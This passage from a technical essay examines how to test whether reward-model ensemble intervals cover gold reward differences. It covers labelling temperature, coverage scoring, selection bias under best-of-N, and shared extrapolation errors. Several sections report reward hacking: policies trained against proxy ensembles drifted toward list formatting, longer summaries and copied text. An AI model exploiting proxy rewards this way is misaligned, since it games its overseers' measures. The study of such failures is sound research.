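4. Train an ensemble on these labels exactly as a developer would.
5. For each test pair, subtract B's score from A's within each member and compute an interval from the resulting differences.
6. Record whether the interval contains $\Delta$ and how wide it is.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with fresh labels and fresh seeds.

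Suppose the gold scores are 1.7 and 0.5 and $T$ is 2. The gold difference is 1.2, so the target is 1.2 divided by $T$, or 0.6, and A wins 65% of the time. Five members predict differences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The multiplier for a nominal 95% interval with five members is 3.04, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 3.04 standard deviations. It runs from 0.22 to 1.00 and contains the target. A tester who forgot to divide by $T$ would check for 1.2 instead and wrongly count a miss.

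The repetitions in step 7 need new labels as well as new seeds. All five members in Coste and colleagues' ensembles trained on the same flipped labels, so any error that those flips caused in all the members would recur in another five trained on the same dataset. Twenty such ensembles would show how much the result depends on the seeds, but they would all share one draw of label noise. Training twenty members once and forming ensembles of five from them has the same weakness, and the 15,504 possible ensembles would also have members in common.

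A method can also resample the data within each ensemble. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so that each member trained on its own half of the data. These weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, close to the values for ordinary resampling with replacement, so in simple models the spread among members should again reflect label noise. A coverage test could measure how far this holds for a fine-tuned language model, but each ensemble would still need new labels because all its members resample the same dataset.

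Repetition takes less compute with ensembles of small heads, but the tester has to repeat every stage that uses the labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten heads with only 20,480 adjustable parameters in total. Retraining only those heads on new labels would keep any errors that the language model had learned from the old labels.

The test also benefits from a control in which the proxy can represent the gold reward, as in most of the simulations with known formulas. If the gold model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final features, the tester can give those features to a proxy that learns only the weights. If the interval method reaches its nominal coverage with this proxy but not with a smaller language model, the likely cause is that the smaller model's features can't reproduce the gold reward. If it fails with both, the interval method itself is suspect.

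### What the labels say about the size of a difference

The target in step 2 is correct only because of how step 3 draws the labels. The table shows the log-odds implied by three labelling methods for the same gold differences, with A's share of wins in brackets.

| Gold difference | Hard labels | Hard labels with 25% flipped | Sampled labels, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Infinite (100%) | 1.10 (75%) | 0.10 (52%) |
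| 0.4 | Infinite (100%) | 1.10 (75%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| 3.0 | Infinite (100%) | 1.10 (75%) | 3.00 (95%) |

A gold difference of 0.4 implies a 60% preference for A, but a hard label always makes A the winner. Multiplying every gold reward by ten wouldn't change any hard labels, so the labels contain no information about the scale of the reward. If a proxy can order every training pair as the gold model does, the log-loss has no minimum. Raising a correct difference from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, and any further increase reduces the loss again. The size of the proxy's differences then depends on when training stops and on any penalty on the weights.

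A small proxy usually can't reproduce the whole gold order, which keeps its reward differences finite. But those differences measure how reliably the proxy can predict the winner rather than how much better the winner is. Suppose there are two kinds of pair, and in both, response A's gold score exceeds response B's by 0.4 on average. The gold differences are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first kind and 1 in the second. The proxy can tell the two kinds apart but can't detect what causes the variation within each. A has the higher gold score in 98% of the first kind and 66% of the second, so a proxy trained on hard labels learns differences of 3.76 and 0.64. With labels sampled at $T = 1$, it would have learned 0.40 and 0.33.

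Gao and colleagues also tried sampled labels, but found the results noisier and returned to hard ones, which was reasonable for their purpose. At a gold difference of 0.4, one hard label identifies the better response, while a majority vote needs about 70 sampled labels to be right 95% of the time. Even with hard labels, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A coverage test with sampled labels will probably need considerably more data before its intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

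### Why random flips don't help

Flipping a fixed share of the labels adds noise but doesn't restore the scale. With a 25% flip rate, the response with the higher gold reward is labeled as preferred 75% of the time, however large or small the margin, so the log-odds are always 1.10 or −1.10.

These log-odds are also inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose three responses have gold rewards A > B > C. The labels imply that A is 1.10 better than B and B is 1.10 better than C, so A should be 2.20 better than C and win 90% of the time. But A beats C only 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards differ by 0.76 between A and B, 0.76 between B and C, and 1.51 between A and C. The predicted preferences are then 68%, 68% and 82%, when all three should be 75%. The fit would be the same for gold rewards of 3.1, 0.1 and 0 as for 2, 1 and 0.

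Coste and colleagues labelled only two responses per prompt, so no such triangle appears within a prompt in their data, but the conflict can still arise across prompts. If a proxy learns how much detail people want, it has to give each level of detail (brief, moderate or thorough) the same reward on every prompt, and flipped labels will push those rewards in incompatible directions.

A constant flip rate also doesn't reflect how people label. In the expert check of Chatbot Arena votes, agreement was higher when the chatbots were further apart in quality. Coste and colleagues chose a rate of 25% because annotators commonly disagree with one another about that much, but the rate at which two people disagree differs from one person's error rate. If each annotator independently departs from the gold order with probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. At $q = 25\%$,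 they agree only 62.5% of the time. Agreement of 75% corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%.

This means that adding intervals to the same proxies and comparing them with gold differences wouldn't be a valid coverage test. It doesn't undermine the paper's conclusions about over-optimisation, which depend on the gold reward of the selected responses.

### Choosing the scale with sampled labels

With sampled labels, the log-odds equal the target $\Delta$ from step 2. Any three responses then fit the Bradley-Terry formula, because dividing every gold reward by $T$ gives a reward function whose differences equal these log-odds.

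The temperature affects both the size of the target and the amount of noise. The last column below assumes that the gold rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| $T$ | Target when the gold difference is 0.4 | Chance that A wins | Share of all labels that contradict the gold order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 27% |
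| 2 | 0.2 | 55% | 37% |

At $T = 1$, the overall rate of contradictory labels is close to Coste and colleagues' 25%, but the errors fall mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. When the gold rewards differ by 3, only 5% of the labels are wrong.

If the gold model learned from human choices with the Bradley-Terry loss and is well calibrated, $T = 1$ is the natural setting. Otherwise, the tester can choose the $T$ that minimizes log-loss on held-out human comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning outside language modelling, sets the scale by convention. It fits a reward to noiseless rankings, which leave the scale arbitrary, then rescales it until the average preference probability is 0.9. With normally distributed gold rewards, as in the table, an average of 0.9 would require a temperature of about 0.27, so the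 simulated annotators would be much more consistent than people usually are.

Standardising the gold scores before drawing the labels also changes the effective temperature. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation of 3 and sampling at $T = 1$ produces the same labels as sampling the original scores at $T = 3$. If the tester standardises only after sampling, as Gao and colleagues could safely do with hard labels, the intervals and the gold differences are in different units.

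Training directly on soft labels would also preserve the scale, but it would remove most of the uncertainty that the intervals are supposed to measure. A single soft label of 60% determines the gold difference exactly, at about 0.4, while even ten thousand sampled labels on the same pair would only give an estimate. Intervals that correctly allow for noise in human choices would look too wide in a test where the proxy was trained without that noise.

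### Can rescaling repair the test?

A tester who already has proxies trained on hard labels could rescale their outputs, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of training new ones. Multiplying every score by the same constant corrects the average scale, but it cannot correct both kinds of pair above, because hard labels distorted them by different amounts. With equal numbers of each kind, the constant that minimises the log-loss on soft labels is about 0.12, which turns the differences of 3.76 and 0.64 into 0.44 and 0.08. The first is close to the average gold difference of 0.4, but the second is far too small.

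Rescaling can also change the width of an ensemble's intervals. Suppose three members learned the same ranking at different scales, and predict differences of 2, 3 and 4 for a pair whose target is 1. Dividing all of them by 3 gives 0.67, 1 and 1.33. Rescaling each member separately could give 1 for all three, so the interval would have zero width. Because separate rescaling discards the disagreement about scale that a shared divisor keeps, the tester has to choose between the two methods before looking at coverage.

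Rescaling still makes sense in some tests. Developers can fit the same kind of constant to held-out human choices, and if they do this in practice, the test should include it. The tester should then estimate the constant from sampled labels on validation pairs, because developers don't have soft labels from the true reward. Fitting one number to thousands of validation pairs carries little risk of overfitting.

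Using the gold differences to adjust the intervals is much harder to defend. Suppose the intervals contain 70% of the targets on the validation pairs. If the errors are normal, making the intervals 1.9 times as wide raises coverage to 95%. Coverage on similar test pairs will then also be close to 95%, because the tester chose the multiplier to produce that coverage. It would be just as close if every interval had the same width and the ensemble's disagreement had no relation to its errors. Trying several temperatures and reporting only the one with the best coverage has a similar effect, but it adjusts the targets instead of the intervals.

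A multiplier chosen using only one gold model could be worth testing unchanged against a second. If widening the intervals by a factor of 1.9 also gave 95% coverage against the second model, this would be evidence that the correction carries over.

### What published experiments measure

A brief search of preprints found no coverage figure for an ensemble of language-model reward models against a gold reward model, though one may exist. The three gold-model studies above instead measure how highly the gold model scores the selected responses or the trained language models' outputs.

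Coste and colleagues come closest to a coverage test, because they also tracked the variance among ensemble members during reinforcement learning. The variance started much higher when some labels were flipped. When the language model was trained on the ensemble's mean, the variance grew about 2.5 times with flipped labels and almost three times without them. So the members' disagreement responds to noise and to unfamiliar responses. But they didn't compare that disagreement with the members' errors in gold differences, as a coverage test requires.

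Of the uncertainty studies discussed earlier, *RewardUQ* and Pan and colleagues don't report coverage of a gold reward, and Liu, Lu and Sun report it only when the gold reward is a known formula. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports pass fractions of 1.0 for its guarantees but warns that they are "trivial consequences of the caps, not coverage". A bound passes every time if limits fixed in advance guarantee it, just as an interval from −100 to 100 always contains a reward that can't leave that range.

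Compute is probably not the main obstacle to a first test. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, but a coverage test needs only two responses per test prompt. Most of its compute would go to training, since twenty ensembles of five members require a hundred training runs. That is feasible with Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies but would take much more compute with their 1.3-billion-parameter ones.

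## How to score coverage

In a coverage test, each training set gives one interval for every test pair. With $M$ training sets and $J$ test pairs, let $h_{mj}$ be 1 if the interval for pair $j$ from training set $m$ contains the gold difference $\Delta_j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Empirical coverage is the average of $h_{mj}$ over training sets, over pairs or over both, and each of these averages measures something different.

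| Average over | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training sets, for one pair | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m h_{mj}$ | How often the method covers this particular difference |
| Pairs, for one training set | $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j h_{mj}$ | How many of this ensemble's intervals are right |
| Both | $\frac{1}{MJ}\sum_m\sum_j h_{mj}$ | The method's coverage for a typical pair and training set |

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) recommends computing the average coverage across training sets separately for each input, then plotting these averages in a histogram. An overall coverage of 95% can come from 95% on every pair, or from 100% on half the pairs and 90% on the rest. With enough training sets, the histogram would distinguish these cases. With only twenty, chance alone makes the averages for single pairs vary by about 5 percentage points.

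### One unlucky training set

In the earlier example with a single weight on length, any single training set gave a coverage of either 0% or 100%. The effect is weaker in models with many weights, but it can still be large. Suppose one response in every test pair is about 200 words longer than the other. Label noise gives the proxy a slightly wrong weight on length, which shifts all the estimated differences together. Half the variance of each estimate comes from this shared error and half from errors that are independent across pairs. The errors are normal, and every interval has the right width for the total variance.

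| Shared error in this training set | Share of intervals that contain the gold difference |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 standard deviation | 96% |
| 2 standard deviations | 78% |
| 3 standard deviations | 41% |

Coverage averaged over training sets is exactly 95%, but about one training set in 22 has a shared error of two standard deviations or more. A tester who drew one of these could check 10,000 pairs, find coverage of 78% or less, and wrongly conclude that the method is overconfident.

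In this example, coverage varies across training sets with a standard deviation of about 8 points. More test pairs can't reduce this variation, so 10,000 pairs from one training set give only as much information about the method's average coverage as seven independent cases. Averaging over twenty training sets reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

### The standard error of a coverage figure

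For $n$ independent cases with coverage $C$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 cases and 95% coverage, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, a figure that *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) also gives for its simulated medical trials. At 50% coverage, it would be 1.58 points. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) uses the same formula to choose the number of repetitions. A standard error of half a point requires 1,900 repetitions if coverage is near 95%, and 10,000 if it might be as low as 50%. Few researchers seem to do this calculation. Of 87 published simulation studies that stated their number of repetitions, only four gave any reason for it.

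The formula fails when every interval hits, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Wilson intervals avoid this problem. *marp* (2026), which describes software for modelling the times between events, reports them for its coverage figures. For 20 hits out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent. Six responses to a prompt form 15 pairs, but anyone who knows how much better A is than each of the other five can work out all 15 differences, so only five are free. An error in A's reward also affects all five pairs that include A. If the hits of two pairs from the same prompt have an average correlation of $\rho$, and each prompt contributes $k$ pairs, the variance of the coverage figure grows by a factor of

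$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With 15 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.2. A test with 200 prompts then has 3,000 pairs but only as much information as about 580 independent ones, so the standard error rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Independent, equally large errors on the six responses would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. A value like 0.3 requires another shared source of error, such as a prompt on which the proxy is unusually inaccurate.

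A tester can estimate the standard error for one trained ensemble without knowing the correlation, by calculating coverage within each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of the 200 results by $\sqrt{200}$. For a claim about the method, the tester should instead calculate coverage for each of the $M$ training sets and divide the standard deviation of those results by $\sqrt M$.

Some methods occasionally fail to return an interval, such as when the fitting algorithm doesn't converge. *marp* calculates coverage among the successful attempts and reports the failure rate separately. Both numbers are necessary. If 100 of 1,000 attempts fail and 855 of the other 900 intervals contain the true value, coverage is 95% among the successes, but the method produced a correct interval in only 85.5% of attempts.

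### Width and the interval score

A method can reach any coverage target without learning anything. For example, it could return the whole number line for 19 pairs out of 20 and a zero-width interval for the twentieth, which gives almost exactly 95% coverage. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the general point that coverage is intuitive but is not a *proper* score. A forecaster can't improve a proper score by reporting something other than their real beliefs.

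The simplest remedy is to also report the average width and a baseline to compare it with. If the gold rewards of responses to a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the range from −2.77 to 2.77 contains 95% of the differences in gold reward between two responses. That interval has a width of 5.5 and requires no reward model, so a proxy's intervals should be much narrower.

The *interval score* combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

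$$S_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-\Delta,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\Delta-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better here. The usual reference, Gneiting and Raftery (2007), uses the opposite sign, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better. For a 95% interval, the factor $2/\alpha$ is 40. The interval from 0.22 to 1.00 in the last section contained its target of 0.6, so its score is its width, 0.78. If the target had been 1.2, the interval would have missed it by 0.20, adding $40 \times 0.20 = 8$ for a score of 8.78.

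The factor of 40 makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40 times as much whenever the gold difference lies above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the gold difference has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying above the interval. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the best expected score comes from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecaster's real beliefs.

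Suppose half the pairs are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.2, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 1. One method gives every pair an interval of the same width, and another adjusts the width to each pair.

| Method | Coverage, easy pairs | Coverage, hard pairs | Overall coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every pair | 100% | 90% | 95% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
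| Width fitted to each pair | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.35 | 2.81 |
| Fitted widths, halved | 67% | 67% | 67% | 1.18 | 5.33 |

Overall coverage doesn't distinguish the first two rows. Average width does, but it would also favour the halved intervals, which have the worst score.

Statisticians designed the interval score for forecasts of random outcomes, but a gold difference is a fixed number. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) applies the score to intervals for a fixed quantity and reports coverage and expected width alongside it. With a single fixed truth, a zero-width interval that happened to equal it would get a perfect score, so the score needs to be averaged over many pairs with a realistic range of gold differences.

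The expected score is also best for intervals that leave 2.5% on each side, which aren't the shortest ones when the posterior is skewed. If the posterior for a difference is exponential with mean 1, the shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.00 and has an expected score of 5.00. The interval with equal tails is wider, from 0.03 to 3.69, but its expected score is lower, at 4.68. Changing the scoring formula wouldn't fix this, since *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports a proof that no score of this kind can have the shortest interval as its optimum.

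Infinite intervals need separate treatment because a single one makes the average score infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones. This is reasonable for describing one method, but it can mislead in a comparison, because a method that returns infinite intervals on hard pairs is then scored only on the easy ones. Replacing each infinite endpoint with the limit of a fixed wide range, the same for all methods, keeps every pair in the comparison.

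### Coverage at several levels

Testers also plot empirical coverage against nominal coverage, because a single nominal level can't show what kind of error the intervals have. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* suggests levels such as 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The table below gives this curve for two faults, assuming normal errors. In the first, every interval is half the correct width. In the second, nine pairs in ten have correct intervals, and on the tenth the proxy's errors are five times as large as its interval assumes.

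| Nominal coverage | Every interval half the correct width | One pair in ten with errors five times too large | The same intervals, widened by 1.745 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| 80% | 48% | 74% | 91% |
| 90% | 59% | 84% | 94% |
| 95% | 67% | 89% | 95% |

Doubling all the widths would fix the first fault at every level, but no single multiplier would do the same for the second. Widening the intervals by a factor of 1.745 gives the right coverage at 95%, but the 50% intervals then contain the truth 70% of the time, because most of the extra width goes to pairs whose intervals were already wide enough.

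### Failures that an average hides

If the pairs with large errors have something in common, a tester can find them by calculating coverage separately for each group of prompts, such as 20 medical prompts in a set of 200.

| Group | Pairs | Hits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Everything else | 2,700 | 2,640 | 97.8% |
| All pairs | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |

The slight overcoverage in the other groups exactly cancels the failure. With the earlier correlation of 0.3, the standard error for the medical group is about 6 percentage points, so 70% is four standard errors too low. Coverage of 88% would have been much harder to distinguish from chance.

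Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found this kind of failure when they computed intervals for models' ranks in simulated competitions. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons contained it at least 98% of the time in both cases. These intervals are for ranks, not rewards, but near-ties are also common among responses to the same prompt, so closely matched responses are a natural group to check.

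The more groups a tester checks, the lower the worst group's coverage will be by chance. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated trials in which ten chatbots competed and a reward model supplied the votes. They reported the lowest coverage among nominal 90% intervals for the 45 differences between chatbots. For their own method, it was 87% or 88%, depending on how the simulated website picked the chatbots to compare. Chance could explain most of that shortfall, because if all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest of 45 independent results would be about 88% on average. A method that ignored the uneven choice of pairs scored 40%, which is too low to be explained by chance. Choosing the groups before looking at the results, and repeating the test for any group that fails, protects against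 false alarms.

The tester can safely group pairs by topic, response length or the proxy's predicted difference, because assigning a pair to one of these groups doesn't require knowing its gold difference. Grouping by the size of the gold difference is riskier, because it can make correct intervals look miscalibrated. In the earlier example of a correct posterior, with a standard normal prior and labels as informative as one measurement with a standard error of 1, the 95% intervals contain the gold difference 99% of the time when its size is below 1, but only 65% of the time when its size is above 2.

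This posterior is correct. The pairs in a group chosen for large gold differences are the ones for which the prior's pull towards zero was a mistake. If the tester groups pairs by the posterior mean instead, coverage is 95% in every group, because the gold difference follows the posterior given the labels, however we use those labels to form groups.

Poor coverage on large gold differences can still matter to a developer, so the tester may want to measure it. The right benchmark is the coverage a correct posterior would achieve in the same groups. To estimate it, the tester can draw one reward function from the posterior, treat it as the gold reward, group the pairs by its differences and count how many intervals contain those differences. Averaging the coverage over many draws shows how much undercoverage comes from the grouping alone.

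### When every interval has to be right

Ranking six responses uses all 15 pairwise reward differences, and one wrong interval can put two responses in the wrong order. The relevant measure is *simultaneous coverage*, the share of prompts for which every interval contains its gold difference. If the six rewards have independent normal errors of equal size and each interval has 95% coverage, all 15 intervals contain their gold differences for only 63% of prompts.

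To raise this to 95%, the intervals must extend 2.85 standard errors either side of the estimate for six responses and 3.54 for twenty, instead of 1.96. These multipliers come from the distribution of the range of several normal variables. When the errors are correlated or differ in size, the multiplier can be found by simulation instead. Sargent and colleagues draw sets of errors using the estimated covariance matrix, record the largest standardised error among all pairs in each draw, and use the appropriate percentile of these maxima as the multiplier.

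Simultaneous intervals also give a range of possible ranks for each response. If the intervals for three of C's differences exclude zero, and show that two of the six responses are better than C and one is worse, C's rank is between 3 and 5. When all 15 intervals contain the true differences, all six ranges contain the true ranks. Chiang and colleagues note that a ranking technically requires simultaneous intervals, but they publish ordinary ones as well because the corrected ones are wider. The ranges of ranks can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of the Arena mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

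Ordinary intervals aren't enough even when the tester picks only the best response, because the winner is whichever response happened to get the highest estimate. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that coverage for each model separately doesn't justify selecting a model after ranking them.

Simultaneous coverage gives one result per prompt. With 200 prompts and 95% coverage, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, regardless of how many pairs each prompt contains.

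### Tuning a multiplier on separate data

Suppose a tester uses the gold differences to choose a multiplier, as in the last section, and widens the intervals until exactly 95 of 100 independent test pairs are hits. With that multiplier, coverage on new pairs will average about 94%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, depending on which 100 pairs were used to choose the multiplier. The tester can't tell from the measured 95% where in this range the true coverage lies.

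The multiplier therefore needs its own data, and the split should be by prompt because pairs from the same prompt share errors. Sargent and colleagues use 20% of the prompts to choose a scale parameter for an AI judge's predictions, and leave those prompts out of the simulation. The same rule applies to anything else the tester adjusts after seeing results, such as the number of ensemble members or the penalty on the weights.

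The tester should choose the multiplier on ensembles from some training sets, then apply it unchanged to ensembles from others. Using separate prompts is not enough if the multiplier comes from the same trained ensemble. In the example of the unlucky training set, a shared error of two standard deviations cut coverage to 78%. A tester with gold differences for other prompts would notice the misses and widen the intervals by 31%, restoring 95% coverage on the test prompts. A developer with the same training set would have no gold differences, so they could not know that the set was unlucky.

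## Coverage on unfamiliar and selected responses

The test pairs so far have been random draws from the same source as the training pairs. In use, intervals also have to hold for responses that best-of-N selection has picked or that reinforcement learning has produced. Intervals with exactly 95% coverage on held-out pairs can have much lower coverage on both kinds of response.

### Keeping the highest estimate

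Suppose a system generates 16 responses to a prompt and estimates how much better each one is than a fixed reference response. All 16 have the same gold reward. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each interval extends 1.96 on either side of its estimate, so each has 95% coverage on its own.

The system keeps the response with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest error. Its interval contains the gold difference only if none of the 16 errors is above 1.96. Each error stays below that value with probability 0.975, so the coverage is

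$$0.975^{16} \approx 0.67.$$

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the number of responses grows.

| Responses | Coverage of the highest estimate | Its average error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 67% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 20% | 2.34 |

Pessimistic selection, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to mathematics and other reasoning tasks, has the same problem. If a system picks the response with the highest lower bound among the 16, that bound is too high whenever any of the 16 bounds is. This happens on 33% of prompts, compared with 2.5% for a response picked at random.

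The example is severe because it assumes equal gold rewards and independent errors. An error shared by all 16 estimates moves them equally, so it doesn't affect which response is selected. Differences in gold reward also make the example less severe, because a response can then be selected for being better. Each row below describes two situations that give the same result, with the spread of gold rewards measured in standard deviations of the error.

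| Correlation of errors, if gold rewards are equal | Spread of gold rewards, if errors are independent | Coverage of the highest estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 81% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.5 arises if the reference response's score is as uncertain as the others, because its error enters every difference. Errors can also be shared within groups. If errors depended only on format and the 16 responses used four formats, there would be only four independent errors, and the winner's coverage would be 90%.

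### Intervals for the winner

Simultaneous intervals are one remedy, since they cover every response, including the winner. With independent errors, they extend 2.95 standard deviations either side instead of 1.96. That is wider than necessary when one response is clearly ahead and selection causes little bias. Zrnic and Fithian (2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*) developed a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between candidates. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) also describes intervals calculated from the distribution of an estimate given that it won, and a hybrid that uses these when the signal is strong and simultaneous intervals otherwise.

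A fresh evaluation of the winner avoids the bias. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes a way to get one from a single set of estimates. For each estimate $X$ with a known standard deviation of 1, the method draws random noise $W$ with the same standard deviation. It selects the response with the highest $X + W$, then computes that response's interval from $X - W$. These are independent because their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(X) - \operatorname{Var}(W) = 0$, so selection doesn't bias the interval. The interval's half-width is $1.96\sqrt2$, or 2.77, for any number of responses, whereas simultaneous intervals for 64 responses need a half-width of 3.35. However, the noise sometimes makes the method select a worse response.

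Training one ensemble on half the labels to select responses, and another on the other half to evaluate them, has a similar effect on label noise. But if both ensembles start from the same pretrained language model, they can inherit the same errors. New human comparisons between the winner and the reference response would avoid this.

A correct reward posterior needs no correction for selection when results are averaged over gold rewards drawn from the prior. When gold rewards vary as much as the errors do, shrinking estimates towards the prior mean removes the winner's average error of 1.25. This works only if the prior is right for the responses the system actually generates.

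### Coverage in the top percentile

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula for how far best-of-$N$ selection moves towards the highest scores. If all the responses that a language model could write to a prompt are ranked by estimated reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the position $u$ of the best of $N$ random responses has density $Nu^{N-1}$. At $N = 64$, half the selected responses come from the top 1.1% of the ranking.

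The paper uses the formula to calculate the winner's expected true reward, but it works for coverage too. If $C(u)$ is the coverage at position $u$, averaged over prompts, the winner's coverage is

$$\int_0^1 C(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Suppose coverage is 95% everywhere except in the top 1% of responses, where it is 50%. A test on random responses would measure 94.6% coverage, which is hard to distinguish from 95%. Coverage on best-of-$N$ winners would be 88% at $N = 16$ and 74% at $N = 64$.

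Gui and colleagues found few cases where the highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures were in code generation. But the study measured correctness, not interval coverage, and 32 responses per prompt are too few to show much about the top 1%. The researchers also warn against extrapolating beyond the size of the pool.

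### When all the members extrapolate alike

The winner's curse can occur even if the intervals have the right coverage for each response considered on its own. Optimisation can also produce responses for which the intervals have the wrong coverage even without this selection effect.

Suppose a response that is $x$ hundred words longer than the reference has a gold advantage of $x - x^2/4$. Extra detail helps at first, and then the response becomes tedious. The training pairs compare the reference with responses 100 words longer. Five ensemble members each fit a straight line, with slopes of 0.70, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.80.

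| Extra words | Gold difference | Estimate and interval | Contains the gold difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | Yes |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.50 ± 0.23 | No |
| 400 | 0 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | No |

The intervals use the multiplier of 3.04 for five ensemble members. They widen with distance from the training data, but far too slowly, because no member learned that extra length eventually stops helping. A language model trained on this reward would keep writing longer responses, moving further into the region where the intervals miss the gold reward.

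In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of agreement in real reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

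The differences appeared under selection. The table shows the average scores of Reddit summaries chosen by one of the largest reward models.

| Which models score the summary | One random summary | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The gap of 0.25 between the first two rows is a winner's curse due to fine-tuning. The further gap of 0.28 comes from errors shared by models from the same pretraining run. Those errors don't cause disagreement in an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, so its intervals would be too narrow for the selected summaries. Varying the pretraining seed reveals them, but not errors that all 25 models share.

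Shared errors of the latter kind became obvious during reinforcement learning. When the team trained an assistant against an ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Training against each member separately generally produced the same kinds of change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but too little far from the training data.

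### How closely spread tracks error

Gleave and Irving came close to testing coverage in an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and used it as the gold model. They sampled new labels from its probabilities and trained ensembles on those labels. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the members' predicted probabilities with the ensemble's error, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the gold model's probabilities.

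The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 for three-member ensembles and at most 0.36 for larger ones. In a separate experiment on human labels, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. The predicted probabilities were still well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

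A correlation of 0.36 can occur even when coverage is good. If every interval had exactly the right width, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the pairs and 1 on the other half, the rank correlation between interval width and error size would be only about 0.35. It would be this low because a single error is weak evidence of the standard deviation it came from. If all pairs were equally uncertain, the correlation would be zero even with perfect coverage. Counting how often the intervals contained the gold difference would have shown whether coverage was poor.

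Ensembles worked better in a small environment with a known reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a two-room world that gave gold reward for staying in the inner room. An agent explored this world while a reward model learned from comparisons of its behaviour. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. With a single reward model, some of the new agents earned almost no gold reward. With the mean of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data.

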